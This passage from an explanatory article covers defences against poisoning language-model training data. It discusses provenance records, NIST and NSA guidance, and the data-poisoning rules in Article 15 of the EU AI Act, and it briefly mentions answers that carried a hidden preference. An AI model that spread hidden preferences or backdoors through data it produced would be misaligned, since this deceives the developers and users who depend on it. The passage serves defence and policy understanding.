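Records work better for material from a few known suppliers, such as commissioned answers, purchased datasets and the output of other models. Records could have shown which model wrote the dull-looking answers that Draganov and colleagues used and what instructions it had, although they would not have revealed the hidden preference in those answers. A developer could also use records to avoid training a model on the output of a suspect one.

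### What official guidance and the law require

The voluntary 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that publishers of training data on the web supply cryptographic checksums and that downloaders verify them. It also describes data cleaning, more robust training methods and trigger reconstruction, along with their limitations.

The AI data security guide that the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies published in May 2025 is also voluntary, but it involves much more record-keeping. It recommends tracking the origin of all data in a signed log that people can add to but not alter, digitally signing each approved revision of a dataset, and regularly reviewing the risks. It also suggests that organisations using someone else's data or model consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised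 data. Such a certificate gives limited assurance, because a supplier could honestly sign one for a dataset with a backdoor that nobody had discovered.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pretrained components. The article names data poisoning but doesn't prescribe a defence or set a number of poisoned examples that a system must withstand.

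These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. General-purpose chatbots are usually not high-risk under the Act. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity, but the article that imposes it doesn't mention data poisoning.
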